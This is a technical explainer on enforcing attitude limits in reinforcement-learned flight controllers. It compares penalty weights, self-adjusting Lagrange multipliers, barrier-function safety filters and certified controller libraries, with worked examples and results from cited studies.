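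The same group's later flights on a real aircraft exposed an error in the simulator. The first controllers oscillated so much that the team had to halve their outputs to keep the aircraft in the air. The simulator assumed a delay of about 10 milliseconds between a command and its effect. Training with 100 milliseconds, which the team believes is well above the true delay, removed almost all of the oscillation. The aircraft still had a steady attitude error that had not appeared in simulation. At a commanded roll of 58°, even a 3° error of this kind would take an aircraft past a 60° limit.

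The figure of one agent in dozens comes from an early system. More recent controllers, including those of the interceptor and the fall-recovery drone, have transferred to hardware more reliably.

### Outbid, never learned or learned too narrowly?

A controller with a 60° roll limit may reach 75° for one of three reasons. Exceeding the limit may earn more task reward than it loses in penalties, training may never have found the better policy, or the policy may keep the limit only in the conditions it trained on. These causes need different remedies. A designer can't identify the cause from the roll angle in a flight log, but can distinguish the three with two tests in the simulator.

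The first test compares the learned controller's return with that of a controller that keeps the limit, such as a hand-tuned one with its target roll capped below 60°. The designer flies both on the same task and scores them with the full training reward. In the turn east, breaking the limit gives the higher return when the penalty is 0.1 per step past 60°, but not when it is 0.4. A policy that still banks to 75° at 0.4 has failed to learn the better turn, and raising the penalty further could make learning harder.

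If the safe controller scores higher, the policy is not the best one under its reward. A lower score is less conclusive, because the designer may have chosen a poor safe controller. Both controllers also need enough flights for rare violations to show up in their averages.

In the second test, the designer counts violations under the training conditions, then counts them again after changing the wind, the starting attitude or the control delay, one at a time.

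| Cause | Safe controller's return in training conditions | Policy's violations | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbid | Lower than the policy's | Already present in training conditions | The penalty or the task reward |
| Never learned | Higher than the policy's | Already present in training conditions | More flights near the limit, a gentler early penalty, better value estimates or another seed |
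| Learned too narrowly | No higher than the policy's | Rare in training conditions, common in new ones | Starting states, disturbances and simulator |

If more training flights near 60° remove the violations without any change in the penalty, the problem was in the learning.

A designer can test for missing recovery skill by restarting flights from the states in which the controller gets into trouble. *SafeExplorer* (2026) does this for simulated walking robots, where a second policy takes over when the main one leaves a chosen region, by replaying the recovery from every state in which the second policy took over. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the recovery policy succeeded from 91.3 percent of these states. With a variant that did less to keep the main policy near states where recovery works, it succeeded from 70.4 percent. On two other robots, both versions recovered about equally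 often, at roughly 97 and 100 percent. The figures come from one training run per case, but they show that measured recovery skill depends on where the main policy leaves the robot. Testing an aircraft from random starting attitudes could therefore give a misleading result too.

Some violations would occur under any controller, so none of these causes explains them. If the best available controller also crosses 60° when started from the state just before the gust, the designer has to examine the aircraft's control power or how close to the limit it was flying.

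## What changes when the penalty weight adjusts itself?

Instead of choosing a penalty weight, the designer can choose the budget and let training find the weight. After each round of training flights, the software measures the average cost C, subtracts the budget d and moves the weight λ in proportion to the difference:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

The step size η sets how fast the weight changes. The maximum keeps the weight from going negative, because a negative weight would reward violations. The adjusted weight is the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem.

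The designer then doesn't need to retune the weight when the task reward changes. In the curved trade-off from the previous section, but with time past 60° of roll penalized instead of time inverted, the right weight for a budget of 5 percent is 40. If the designer doubles the task reward, the right weight becomes 80. The update can find either value.

### Five rounds by hand

In that trade-off, the best policy under a weight λ spends 10 − λ/8 percent of its time past the 60° limit. One round of training rarely reaches the best policy, so suppose each round moves the policy halfway there. The budget for time past the limit is 5 percent, and the weight moves by 8 for each percentage point of excess. Training starts with a weight of 0 and a policy that spends 10 percent of its time past the limit.

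| Round | Time past 60° | Excess (percentage points) | New weight | Time past 60° if the new weight stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | +5 | 40 | 5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | +2.5 | 60 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 0 | 60 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 3.75% | −1.25 | 50 | 3.75% |
| 5 | 3.75% | −1.25 | 40 | 5% |

The weight reaches the right value after one round. But the policy has not yet adapted to it, so the aircraft is still over budget at the next measurement and the weight rises to 60. In round 3 the aircraft meets its budget exactly, but the weight is far too high, so the time past 60° keeps falling. The weight then falls too far, to 35, and by round 8 the aircraft is over budget again at 5.3 percent.

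A step size of 1 would prevent the swing, but the aircraft would then still be above 5.5 percent in round 15.

The swings die out here because the policy responds smoothly to the weight. With only the two manoeuvres of the previous section, the best policy switches abruptly at a weight of 40. The weight can then stay near 40 while the policy alternates between too much inverted flight and none. Inverted flight averaged over many rounds may match the budget, but no single round's policy does, and the designer usually keeps only one.

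### PPO with a second value estimate

The usual implementation is PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the multiplier to PPO. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a simulated drone to fly among up to 300 cylinders in a 40-metre square. The policy chooses a velocity and a conventional controller tilts the drone to follow it, so the limit applies to distance from obstacles, not attitude. The cost is 1 for a collision or a serious boundary violation, plus a margin term that grows linearly once an obstacle is closer than a set distance. The equivalent for a roll limit would be a cost of 1 past 60° and a ramp starting at, say, 54°.

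Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current policy flies a batch of flights, and the software records the reward and the cost at every step.
2. For each action, the software estimates the reward advantage A_R, which is how much more reward followed than the value network predicted. A second network predicts cost, and gives the cost advantage A_C in the same way.
3. PPO updates the policy using A_R − λA_C in place of the usual advantage.
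4. The multiplier moves according to the batch's average cost.

If an action brings 2 more reward and 0.5 more cost than expected, its combined advantage at λ = 1 is 1.5, so PPO makes the action more likely. At λ = 10 the combined advantage is −3, so PPO makes it less likely.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) keeps separate estimates of reward and cost, because a single network trained to predict reward minus λ times cost would be out of date whenever λ changed. It also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, because a large λ would otherwise cause destructively large policy updates. At λ = 9, reward then has a weight of one tenth and cost a weight of nine tenths.

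Adding the cost and multiplier raised the drone's success rate, which counts only flights that reach the goal without a collision:

| Obstacles | PPO with the team's sensor network | With cost and multiplier | With gradually harder training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 97% | 97% |
| 200 | 70% | 91% | 95% |
| 300 | 66% | 87% | 95% |

The reward in all three versions already included a penalty of 50 for a collision and a term for keeping away from obstacles, so the gain came on top of fixed penalties. Adjusting the weight may not have caused the gain, because the cost also gave the learner a new warning signal near obstacles, and the team did not test that signal with a fixed weight.

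### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues recognised the multiplier update as integral control, a familiar method in control engineering that adds up past errors. When an integral controller is badly tuned, its output oscillates a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. In the hand-worked run, the weight likewise peaks as the cost passes through the budget.

Their remedy is the PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

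λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I × I + K_D × max(0, C − C_prev))

Here, I is the running total of the excess, kept at zero or above, and C_prev is the previous round's cost. The proportional term responds to the present excess and falls to zero when the excess does. The derivative term responds when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the budget.

Suppose K_P and K_I are 8 and K_D is 0 in the example. After round 1 the weight is 8 × 5 + 8 × 5 = 80, which pushes the policy towards 0 percent, and the policy moves half of the way there, to 5 percent. In round 2 the excess is zero, so the proportional term disappears and the weight drops to 40, where it stays. These gains happen to fit the example perfectly, but in real training the policy's response is unknown and the measured cost is noisy.

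Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals while avoiding hazards. A faster integral term alone also removed the oscillation, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and reduced the reward. Adding the proportional term damped the swings when the integral term ran at moderate speeds, and it kept the reward high. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in a task with a four-legged robot.

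They also rescaled the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Learning was then almost identical when they multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. Without rescaling, each case would have needed its own gains.

Later results are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and a plain one, even after considerable tuning. Belouadah and colleagues ran tests on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. On one navigation task, the PID version earned a reward of 6.4 at an average cost of 25.1, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 21.8 at an average cost of 22.0. The cost budget was 25. The PID version did as well or better on several walking and running tasks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the remaining violations to lag and sensitivity to the gains.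 Their controller, which estimates and cancels disturbances, reduced violations by up to 74 percent.

### Steps that stay near the budget

Another approach is to check the cost before accepting each policy update. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) estimate how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost. They then choose the change that maximizes predicted reward while keeping the predicted cost within the budget and the new policy within a set distance δ of the old one, called the trust region. The algorithm, CPO, computes a new multiplier for every update, so it doesn't carry over an outdated one.

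Because the predictions are approximate, CPO shortens a step that fails the conditions on the sampled data. If no step within the trust region can meet the budget, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce cost.

The theory limits how far one update can exceed the budget:

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400ε. If the cost is at most 1 per time step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee adds nothing once ε passes about 0.07. The formula shows why small policy updates help, but it is too loose to certify a flight controller.

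In experiments with simulated robots, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while an ordinary multiplier often over- or undershot. With the multiplier, one four-legged robot roughly met its limit until it learned to run, around round 350. The multiplier then had to increase faster than its update rule allowed. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept simpler robots safe but greatly reduced their reward. Fixed weights were also hard to set for the four-legged robot. A weight of 1 led to massive violations, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

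A method that stays near the budget can still exceed it. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, where the budget was 25, CPO averaged 33.3 on one navigation task and 28.1 on a hopping task.

### Three proposals from 2026

The method that Belouadah and colleagues propose, CSPO, adds a correction that acts only while the policy is over budget. Its strength depends on how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy. If the excess is g and the gradient of the cost has length s, the shortest step back to the budget has a length of about g/s. CSPO therefore raises the effective multiplier to

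λ + αg/s²,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the excess to remove at once. With g = 2 and α = 0.5, the addition is 0.06 when s is 4, and 4 when s is 0.5. Where cost responds strongly, a large correction would overshoot, and where it barely responds, a small one would achieve little. The addition vanishes within the budget, so it does not change which policies solve the problem.

The team compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, using five random seeds. CSPO's average cost was within the budget of 25 on all nine. On the four navigation tasks, it also had the highest return of any method within the budget. But on HalfCheetah, a running task, it had a return of 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, while an older method, FOCOPS, had a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3. The team warns that sparse or discontinuous costs make the gradient noisy, and a cost that jumps from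 0 to 1 at 60° of roll is discontinuous.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, combine the multiplier with a squared penalty on the excess. The multiplier removes the slight overshoot that a squared penalty alone leaves, so the squared term no longer needs an enormous weight. A variant, PPO-EAL-m, raises the multiplier when the cost is rising and lowers it when the cost is falling.

The team tested both versions on four simulated tasks (two balancing problems, a robot arm and a walking robot) against ordinary PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and two penalty-based methods. The walking robot had three limits at once:

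| | Joint position violations | Joint speed violations | Joint torque violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 1% | 0.1% | 0.005% | |
| PPO | 8.3% | 0.40% | 0.014% | 27.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.78% | 0.076% | 0.0043% | 27.1 |
| PPO-EAL-m | 0.84% | 0.081% | 0.0036% | 27.6 |

PPO-Lagrangian also met the limits in all four tasks, but PPO-EAL earned more reward. The difference was small for the walking robot but large for the arm, where PPO-EAL-m earned 33.7 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 18.7. Making the squared term more than 20 times as heavy caused violations, and very tight budgets sometimes did too. A policy trained with PPO-EAL also raised the success rate and lowered the peak contact force when the team ran it on a real arm that assembles gears.

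Both methods still correct mainly after the cost exceeds the budget. A multiplier that starts at zero applies no penalty until then. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a logarithmic barrier that rises as the average cost nears the budget.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the multiplier itself act early. Their method, SDLA, calculates it afresh from each batch of flights. Up to a cap, the multiplier satisfies

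λ = β(C + m − d),

or is zero if the bracket is negative. Here m is a second average of the cost, in which flights with a high reward after the penalty count for more. If every flight has the same cost, m equals C and the penalty begins at half the budget. With the team's β of 0.1 and a budget of 25, the multiplier is 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the budget. If the most rewarding flights are also the most dangerous, m is larger and the penalty begins sooner.

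On five simulated robots with speed limits, the team compared the PPO version of SDLA with six PPO-based methods, including PPO-Lagrangian. For the robot Ant, the share of training updates over budget fell from 38.7 percent with PPO-Lagrangian to 6.7 percent with SDLA, at almost the same reward. For Walker2d, it fell from 41.7 to 13.0 percent. SDLA's multiplier changed about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, so a steadier penalty weight does not explain the improvement. A variant that started penalising at half the budget exceeded the budget in 24.8 percent of Ant's updates, which suggests that the second average matters.

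The team also tested SDLA on HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks, each with three difficulty levels, in which the policy acts from first-person images. SDLA was the only one of seven methods to keep its average cost within budget in all 18 settings. In each setting, it also earned the highest reward of the methods that met the budget. The baseline results came from archived runs. SDLA does not always use the whole budget. In one setting, its cost was 12.8 out of an allowed 50, but it still earned more than twice the reward of the PID method.

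### An average over training flights

All these methods control average cost, so some episodes can still be much worse than the average. In a Safety Gym task with a simulated car, *Saute RL* reports a mean cost of 13.7 per episode with a PID multiplier, but a cost of at least 48 in the worst 10 percent of episodes and at least 83 in the worst 1 percent. Some researchers replace the single multiplier with a network that sets one for each state, which allows tighter control in dangerous states. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such networks amplify the oscillations that already occur with a single multiplier.

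The update also needs violations to learn the weight. These do no damage in a simulator, but any of them could damage a real aircraft. The policy is normally fixed after training, so the multiplier doesn't rise if the wind is stronger than in the training flights.

Rare violations, which already make a fixed penalty hard to learn from, also make a self-adjusting weight erratic. The earlier policy crosses 60° in one flight in 1,000. With 100 flights per round and a budget of one crossing in 2,000 flights, the weight drifts down in the many rounds without a crossing, and a round with one crossing raises it by 19 times as much as each quiet round lowered it. If training episodes end at 45° of roll, no crossings are recorded and the weight falls to zero.

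### When no policy can meet the budget

If every policy exceeds the budget, C − d is positive in every round and the weight keeps rising. This is especially likely with a budget of zero, where the update can never lower the weight because the average cost cannot be negative. Suppose gusts push the aircraft past 60° for 0.1 percent of the time whatever the controller does. With the step size from the hand-worked run, the weight rises by 0.8 per round and reaches 800 after 1,000 rounds. If the objective is divided by 1 + λ, the task reward is then scaled to about 0.1 percent of its original size, and training barely rewards the policy for doing its task.

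A zero budget also breaks an assumption behind much of the theory, including that of CSPO. The theory assumes that some policy has a cost below the budget, but no policy can have a cost below zero.

Yet only a budget of zero protects every flight, because the average can't be zero if any flight has a violation. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) found in *AutoCost* that neither PPO-Lagrangian nor CPO reached zero on Safety Gym, even after training had settled. A negative budget, which no policy can meet, made CPO ignore reward entirely and eliminate violations, but performance fell sharply. The negative budget made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

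PPO-Lagrangian did improve when He and colleagues applied a cost earlier, for every movement towards a hazard. Violations fell almost to zero and the reward remained satisfactory, but the same cost ruined CPO's reward. The team then used an automated search to find a small network that supplied the extra cost. With this network, both algorithms reached zero violations on the tasks tested.

Many implementations cap the multiplier, which acts as a fixed penalty weight for as long as it stays at the cap. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, for example, clips it in states that have no safe action, where the ideal value is infinite. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives how high the cap must be for any reduction in cost to outweigh any gain in reward. For rewards of at most 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent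 chance of a cost of 1 arriving 100 steps later, the formula gives a cap of about 27,000. Yu and colleagues use a cap of 10.

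## Can the limit be enforced outside the reward?

Penalties, budgets and multipliers discourage unsafe commands but still let the policy issue them. A designer can instead prevent unsafe commands from reaching the motors. A safety filter checks each command the policy issues and changes it if it would lead to a violation. A certified action set lets the policy choose only among controllers the designer has already shown to be safe. With either design, doubling the task reward does not change the attitude limit.

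### The smallest safe change

Take roll alone, with φ the roll angle, p the roll rate and u the roll acceleration that the policy requests. After a time step of 0.01 seconds, the roll will be about

φ + 0.01p + 0.0001u.

Keeping this at or below 60° puts a ceiling on u:

u ≤ (60° − φ − 0.01p)/0.0001.

The filter passes a request below the ceiling unchanged and replaces a higher one with the ceiling, the nearest permitted value. If the command has several components, such as torques about three axes, the filter finds the permitted command u closest to the policy's request u₀ by minimising |u − u₀|² subject to one inequality per limit. This is a quadratic program, and a small one is quick enough to solve at every time step.

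A filter that looks only one step ahead can react too late. Suppose the aircraft is at 58° and rolling at a steady 100° per second, and its control surfaces can produce at most 1,000°/s² of roll acceleration. The filter's ceiling on roll acceleration is 10,000°/s², so it accepts any command. One step later, at 59°, the ceiling is zero. At 60° it is −10,000°/s², ten times what the surfaces can deliver. The aircraft needs about 5° to stop rolling, so it should have started braking at 55° and instead ends up near 65°.

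### Slowing down before the limit

A control barrier function makes the filter act earlier. The designer chooses a margin h that is positive inside the limit and zero on it, and requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −γh.

The maximum rate at which the margin can shrink is then proportional to the margin that remains. For h = 60° − φ, the condition on the roll rate is p ≤ γ(60° − φ). With γ = 3 per second, the aircraft may roll outwards at up to 90° per second at 30° of bank, up to 30° per second at 50°, and not at all at 60°.

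The command sets the roll acceleration, not the roll rate, so the filter has to apply the idea twice. It treats the unused roll rate, 3(60° − φ) − p, as a second margin and limits how fast that one shrinks, say with a factor of 5. The result is

u ≤ 15(60° − φ) − 8p.

At a roll angle of 20° and a roll rate of 50°/s, the aircraft may accelerate its roll by up to 200°/s². At 40° and the same rate, it must slow its roll by at least 100°/s², although the limit is still 20° away. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) uses the same two-stage condition to keep a drone away from obstacles, because acceleration affects position only through speed.

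If both margins start at zero or above, and the filter can always find a command that meets the condition, neither margin ever becomes negative. The states where both margins are zero or above then form an invariant set. The filter reduces agility somewhat. At 50° of roll the rule allows 30° per second, but an aircraft that can brake at 1,000°/s² could stop within the remaining 10° from 141° per second. A larger γ permits faster rolling near the limit but requires harder braking.

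For tilt in any direction, the margin can be

h = cos(tilt) − 0.5,

which is zero at 60° and −1.5 upside down. Let (g_x, g_y, g_z) be the direction of gravity as seen from the body, with (0, 0, 1) for an upright vehicle, so that g_z = cos(tilt). If the vehicle rolls at a rate ω_x and pitches at a rate ω_y, then g_z changes at the rate g_x ω_y − g_y ω_x. Torque changes ω_x and ω_y, so differentiating once more gives an inequality that is linear in torque. This one barrier covers roll, pitch and every combination of the two.

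### Five inequalities for a quadrotor

Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, built a filter of this general kind for a simulated quadrotor with limits of 60° on roll and pitch. The policy outputs a total thrust and three torques, and the filter corrects only the torques. It predicts the direction of gravity one step ahead as

g_next ≈ g_const + Mτ,

where τ is the torque and g_const is where gravity would point without it. The matrix M depends on the drone's attitude and inertia and on the square of the time step, because torque first has to change the rotation rate before it can change the attitude. The filter requires the predicted g_x and g_y to stay between −0.866 and 0.866, which is sin 60°. That gives four linear inequalities in the torque.

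A fifth inequality limits an energy-like quantity,

V = ½q_g × (tilt error)² + ½q_ω × (rotation rate)²,

where q_g and q_ω are fixed weights. The filter requires V to fall at a rate of at least cV. With c = 2 per second, for example, V would drop to 14 percent of its value within a second. This condition is meant to damp the rotation that remains after a recovery, which the tilt inequalities ignore.

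The filter then finds the torque closest to the policy's request that satisfies all five inequalities. Since torque has three components, at most three independent inequalities can be tight at once, which leaves 26 combinations to check. The exact version of CALOS computes the best torque for each combination and keeps the closest valid one. A faster version approximates the answer. Either can run inside thousands of simulated drones during training.

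The team trained six policies with PPO, each for about a billion steps, to follow a moving target. One trained without a filter, and the others trained with the tilt inequalities alone, the energy condition alone, the two applied in turn, or one of the two versions of CALOS. The table gives the average sideways tracking error on the training path and on two new paths that began far from the target. The last two columns come from a separate test on the training path that also began far from the target.

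| Controller | Error, training path | Error, harder path | Error, circle | Maximum roll | Most steps in a row past 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no filter | 0.157 m | 0.171 m | 0.165 m | 116.9° | 6 |
| Tilt inequalities | 0.081 m | 0.107 m | 0.040 m | 68.7° | 3 |
| Energy condition | 0.127 m | 0.256 m | 0.569 m | 180.0° | 27 |
| Tilt and energy in turn | 0.108 m | 0.243 m | 0.352 m | 175.4° | 14 |
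| CALOS, approximate | 0.062 m | 0.076 m | 0.043 m | 71.5° | 3 |
| CALOS, exact | 0.069 m | 0.113 m | 0.042 m | 99.9° | 9 |

On the training path without an offset, exact CALOS never exceeded the roll limit, and its tracking error was 56 percent lower than that of plain PPO. Cesareo and colleagues say it tracked better because training avoided unrecoverable attitudes, so the policy learned from useful flights. They describe plain PPO as unconstrained, so the comparison shows what a filter adds to a policy with no attitude limit, but not how a well-chosen penalty would have performed.

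The energy condition did badly alone because the team applied it by scaling down the whole torque. When the drone was far from its target and needed torque to recover, the scaling reduced it to almost nothing. Combining the conditions in one optimisation removed that fault. Even so, the tilt inequalities alone gave the lowest maximum roll, and the drone tracked the circle about as well with them as with CALOS.

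The same test also counted episodes with a violation, but these counts can't be converted into rates because the total number of episodes is unclear. The table's caption gives a total of 200, while its entries run as high as 4,096, the number of drones simulated in parallel during training.

### A way past the tilt inequalities

The optimisation found a valid torque at every step of every test, yet the drone reached 99.9° of roll. This may be partly because the inequalities do not fully express a 60° limit. They bound g_x and g_y but not g_z, so an inverted drone, with gravity at (0, 0, −1), satisfies all four. The sin² penalty does not penalise an inverted drone either.

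The drone can reach that attitude without crossing a bound. Since g_y = sin(roll) × cos(pitch), g_y cannot exceed 0.866 once the drone has pitched by 30°, whatever the roll. A drone that tips over diagonally, equally towards its front and its side, never exceeds 0.71 on either component. The energy condition favours upright flight, but a third bound, g_z ≥ 0.5, would impose the limit directly and would also be linear in torque.

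Two other features of the method could have contributed. The tilt inequalities cover only the next step, so they can require braking too late. The optimisation also has no torque limit, so its solution can require more torque than the motors can produce. Because each filter had its own trained policy, some of the difference between 68.7° and 99.9° may come from the policies.

### Leaving the path to hold the limit

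*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier functions with 30° limits on roll and pitch to a simulated fixed-wing aircraft. A conventional controller flies the aircraft, and a learned component corrects for errors in its aerodynamic model. A filter based on the barrier functions determines the final commands to the control surfaces. The learned component's reward contains no penalty for attitude.

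In the published test, the guidance software commands a heading change of 100° at 30 seconds, a climb of 250 metres at 35 seconds and a return to the first heading at 60 seconds. Without the filter, the conventional controller exceeds the roll limit. With it, the aircraft stays within both limits, but at about 35 and 65 seconds it stops following the guidance software's attitude commands. At the aircraft's initial speed of 30 metres per second, a level turn through 100° takes about 9 seconds at 30° of bank and 5 seconds at 45°. A penalty would let the aircraft bank more steeply to save those 4 seconds if the reward for doing so outweighed the penalty, whereas the filter always enforces the limit, even when that delays the turn.

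The barrier condition needs a prediction of how the aircraft will respond, but the aerodynamic model is wrong by an unknown amount. Raguse and colleagues therefore add a disturbance observer, which estimates the error from the difference between predicted and actual rotation. The filter then needs a safety margin only for the part of the error that the observer has not yet estimated. A larger margin would also be safe, but the filter would intervene more often.

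The learned component can also work against the filter. When the filter changes a command, the aircraft stops responding as the conventional controller expects, and the learned component treats the difference as a modelling error. The team prevents this by feeding each filter correction into the reference model, so that the expected response changes too. In a run without this step, the learned corrections grew until they hit a preset bound. The design was tested in only one simulated scenario, which shows that it can hold the limits but not how often it would fail.

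### Letting the policy choose only safe controllers

Actions chosen from a certified set need no correction during flight. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, gave a simulated quadrotor a library of 81 feedback controllers, which differ in how strongly they respond to errors. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy picks one of these controllers rather than issuing a torque itself.

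Each controller being stable is not enough to make this safe. Software that alternates between two stable controllers can still build up an oscillation, in the way that well-timed pushes build up the motion of a swing. The team rules this out by finding one energy-like quantity V that works for the whole library. If z lists the 14 tracking errors and s measures how abruptly the planned path changes, then under every controller

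rate of change of V ≤ −α|z|² + βs².

The first term reduces the errors, and the second can increase them. The first is always larger far enough from the target, so V cannot grow past a certain value ρ, whichever controller is active. All the controllers share V, so it does not jump when the policy switches. The states with V ≤ ρ therefore form an invariant set, and the designer checks that this set fits inside the error limits.

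The proof holds for any sequence of choices, including the random ones a policy makes early in training, so the reward has no safety penalty. It still deducts a little for tilt, rotation and effort, but these terms are preferences, and the proof does not depend on them.

An earlier version of the work, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), gave each controller its own V, which leaves a gap in the argument for switching. It also kept large penalties for unsafe endings. Its tests still separate safety from skill well. A policy that chose controllers at random completed all 40 test flights safely, and pitch never exceeded 19°. But it lost about 26 percent more reward than the trained policy and switched controllers 987 times per flight, compared with 27 for the trained policy.

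In the later work, the team started 700 flights at up to 90 percent of the certified value of V, with fixed, learned and random choices of controller. All stayed inside the set, and tilt never exceeded 36°. The team then tested conditions that the proof does not cover, and compared the library with another whose controllers were individually stable but for which the team found no common V. To count as safe, a flight had to keep tilt below about 60° and meet other conditions.

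| Condition | Safe flights, certified library | Safe flights, uncertified library |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 100% | 100% |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% | 100% |
| Sensor delay of 60 ms | 100% | 2% |
| Delay, wind, noise and model errors together | 100% | 0% |

No policy stayed safe with a delay of 100 milliseconds. The proof also covers only bounds on tracking errors in a model without delay or motor limits. The 60° tilt figure is a test criterion, so it would have to be added to the certified set before anyone could call it a guaranteed attitude limit.

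The restriction leaves less for learning to improve. Using the library's middle controller throughout gave a hovering error of 13.3 millimetres, which the trained policy cut to 10.9. A policy limited to these controllers could not learn an inverted recovery like the jet trainer's, because they all drive the drone towards hover.

### Removing dead ends in hypersonic flight

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) builds a separate set of permitted commands for each state. The simulated vehicle has 20 possible commands, each combining one of five angles of attack with one of four throttle settings. The method divides height, speed, flight-path angle and mass into about 10,000 cells and simulates every command from one representative point in each cell.

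A command fails if it breaks a hard limit on the next step. The software deletes every cell in which all 20 commands fail. It then deletes every cell from which all commands lead to a failure or a deleted cell, and repeats this second step until there are no more cells to delete. Each remaining cell has at least one command that leads to another remaining cell, and the policy may use only such commands during training and flight. This removes states like the 60° roll at 100° per second in the earlier example, and the states that inevitably lead to them.

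The hard limits concern load, air pressure, heating and Mach number. The model omits roll, and keeping the flight path within 5° of level is only a preference, which the reward encourages with penalties. In the one simulated flight that Rastgoftar shows, the vehicle starts outside that range and returns to it without breaking a hard limit. The method checks only one point per grid cell, so the guarantee applies to the simplified grid, and a real state near the edge of a cell could behave differently. A finer grid would help, but the number of cells grows quickly with each added variable.

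### Weak motors and no valid command

A barrier condition can be impossible to meet while the aircraft is still recoverable. In the roll example, an aircraft that passes through level at 180° per second must brake at 540°/s² to meet the condition. If its control surfaces can produce only 400°/s², the filter has no valid command, although full braking would stop the roll at about 41°.

Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2025) tested this problem on a simulated 28-gram quadrotor in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*. They limited total rotation away from level hover to 60°, which rules out inversion, but yaw also counts toward the limit. The drone may rotate at up to 5 radians per second, but its torque limit is so low that stopping from that rate would take about 119° of rotation. Meeting separate limits on angle and rate therefore does not guarantee that the drone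 can stay within 60°.

The team computed an invariant set in advance, and a backup controller that keeps the drone inside it under a bounded disturbance without exceeding the torque limit. In flight, the filter blends in more of the backup as the drone nears the edge of the set. The team also ran a standard barrier filter for comparison.

| Task | Steps with no valid command, barrier filter | First violation, barrier filter | Largest rotation, invariant-set filter |
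|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to a point about 2 m away | 0% | none | 21° |
| Fly to a point about 29 m away | 91% | 0.54 s | 45° |
| Circle with a 5 m radius | 82% | 1.69 s | 48° |

In both harder tasks, the drone with the barrier filter ended up rotated by 180°. That filter did not account for the disturbance, and its settings allowed a fast approach to the limit, so a more cautious version might have lasted longer. The invariant-set filter has the torque limit built into its design and does not depend on such tuning.

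Designers also have to decide what happens when a filter finds no valid command. Pordal and colleagues let the barrier filter violate its condition by as little as possible, using another weight to penalize the violation. CALOS would send the motors the policy's original command, limited to what they can physically do, even though that command failed the filter's safety check. A tested recovery controller would be a better fallback, provided it can still recover from that state.

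All of these calculations start from a model of the vehicle. CALOS assumes that torque follows a command instantly, and Cesareo and colleagues say the lag of real rotors is an obstacle to using it on hardware. Some filters, such as *FAITH* (2026), instead use data to learn when to intervene, along with a backup policy.

### A policy that relies on its filter

Filtering during training lets the policy learn on the system it will fly. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) used a filter that simulates several steps ahead and accepts a command only if the drone can still reach an invariant set. A policy trained without the filter tracked its path poorly on a real quadrotor once the filter was added. It kept issuing unsafe commands that the filter stopped, which makes the motion jerky. Training with the filter gave smoother and more accurate flight.

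A policy trained with a filter may not behave safely without it. If the filter limits the aircraft to 60° of roll during the turn east, a policy that requests 90° gets the same turn and reward as one that requests 60°, so the reward does not teach the policy to stay within the limit. If the filter later fails, the policy that requests 90° will roll the aircraft to 90°.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss of information action aliasing. If the filter's ceiling is 70°/s², requests for 100 and 2,000 both become 70, and the learner gets no information about which was closer to being safe. The common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so the designer again has to choose a weight. A badly chosen weight affects how well the policy flies, but it does not change the limit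 while the filter is working.

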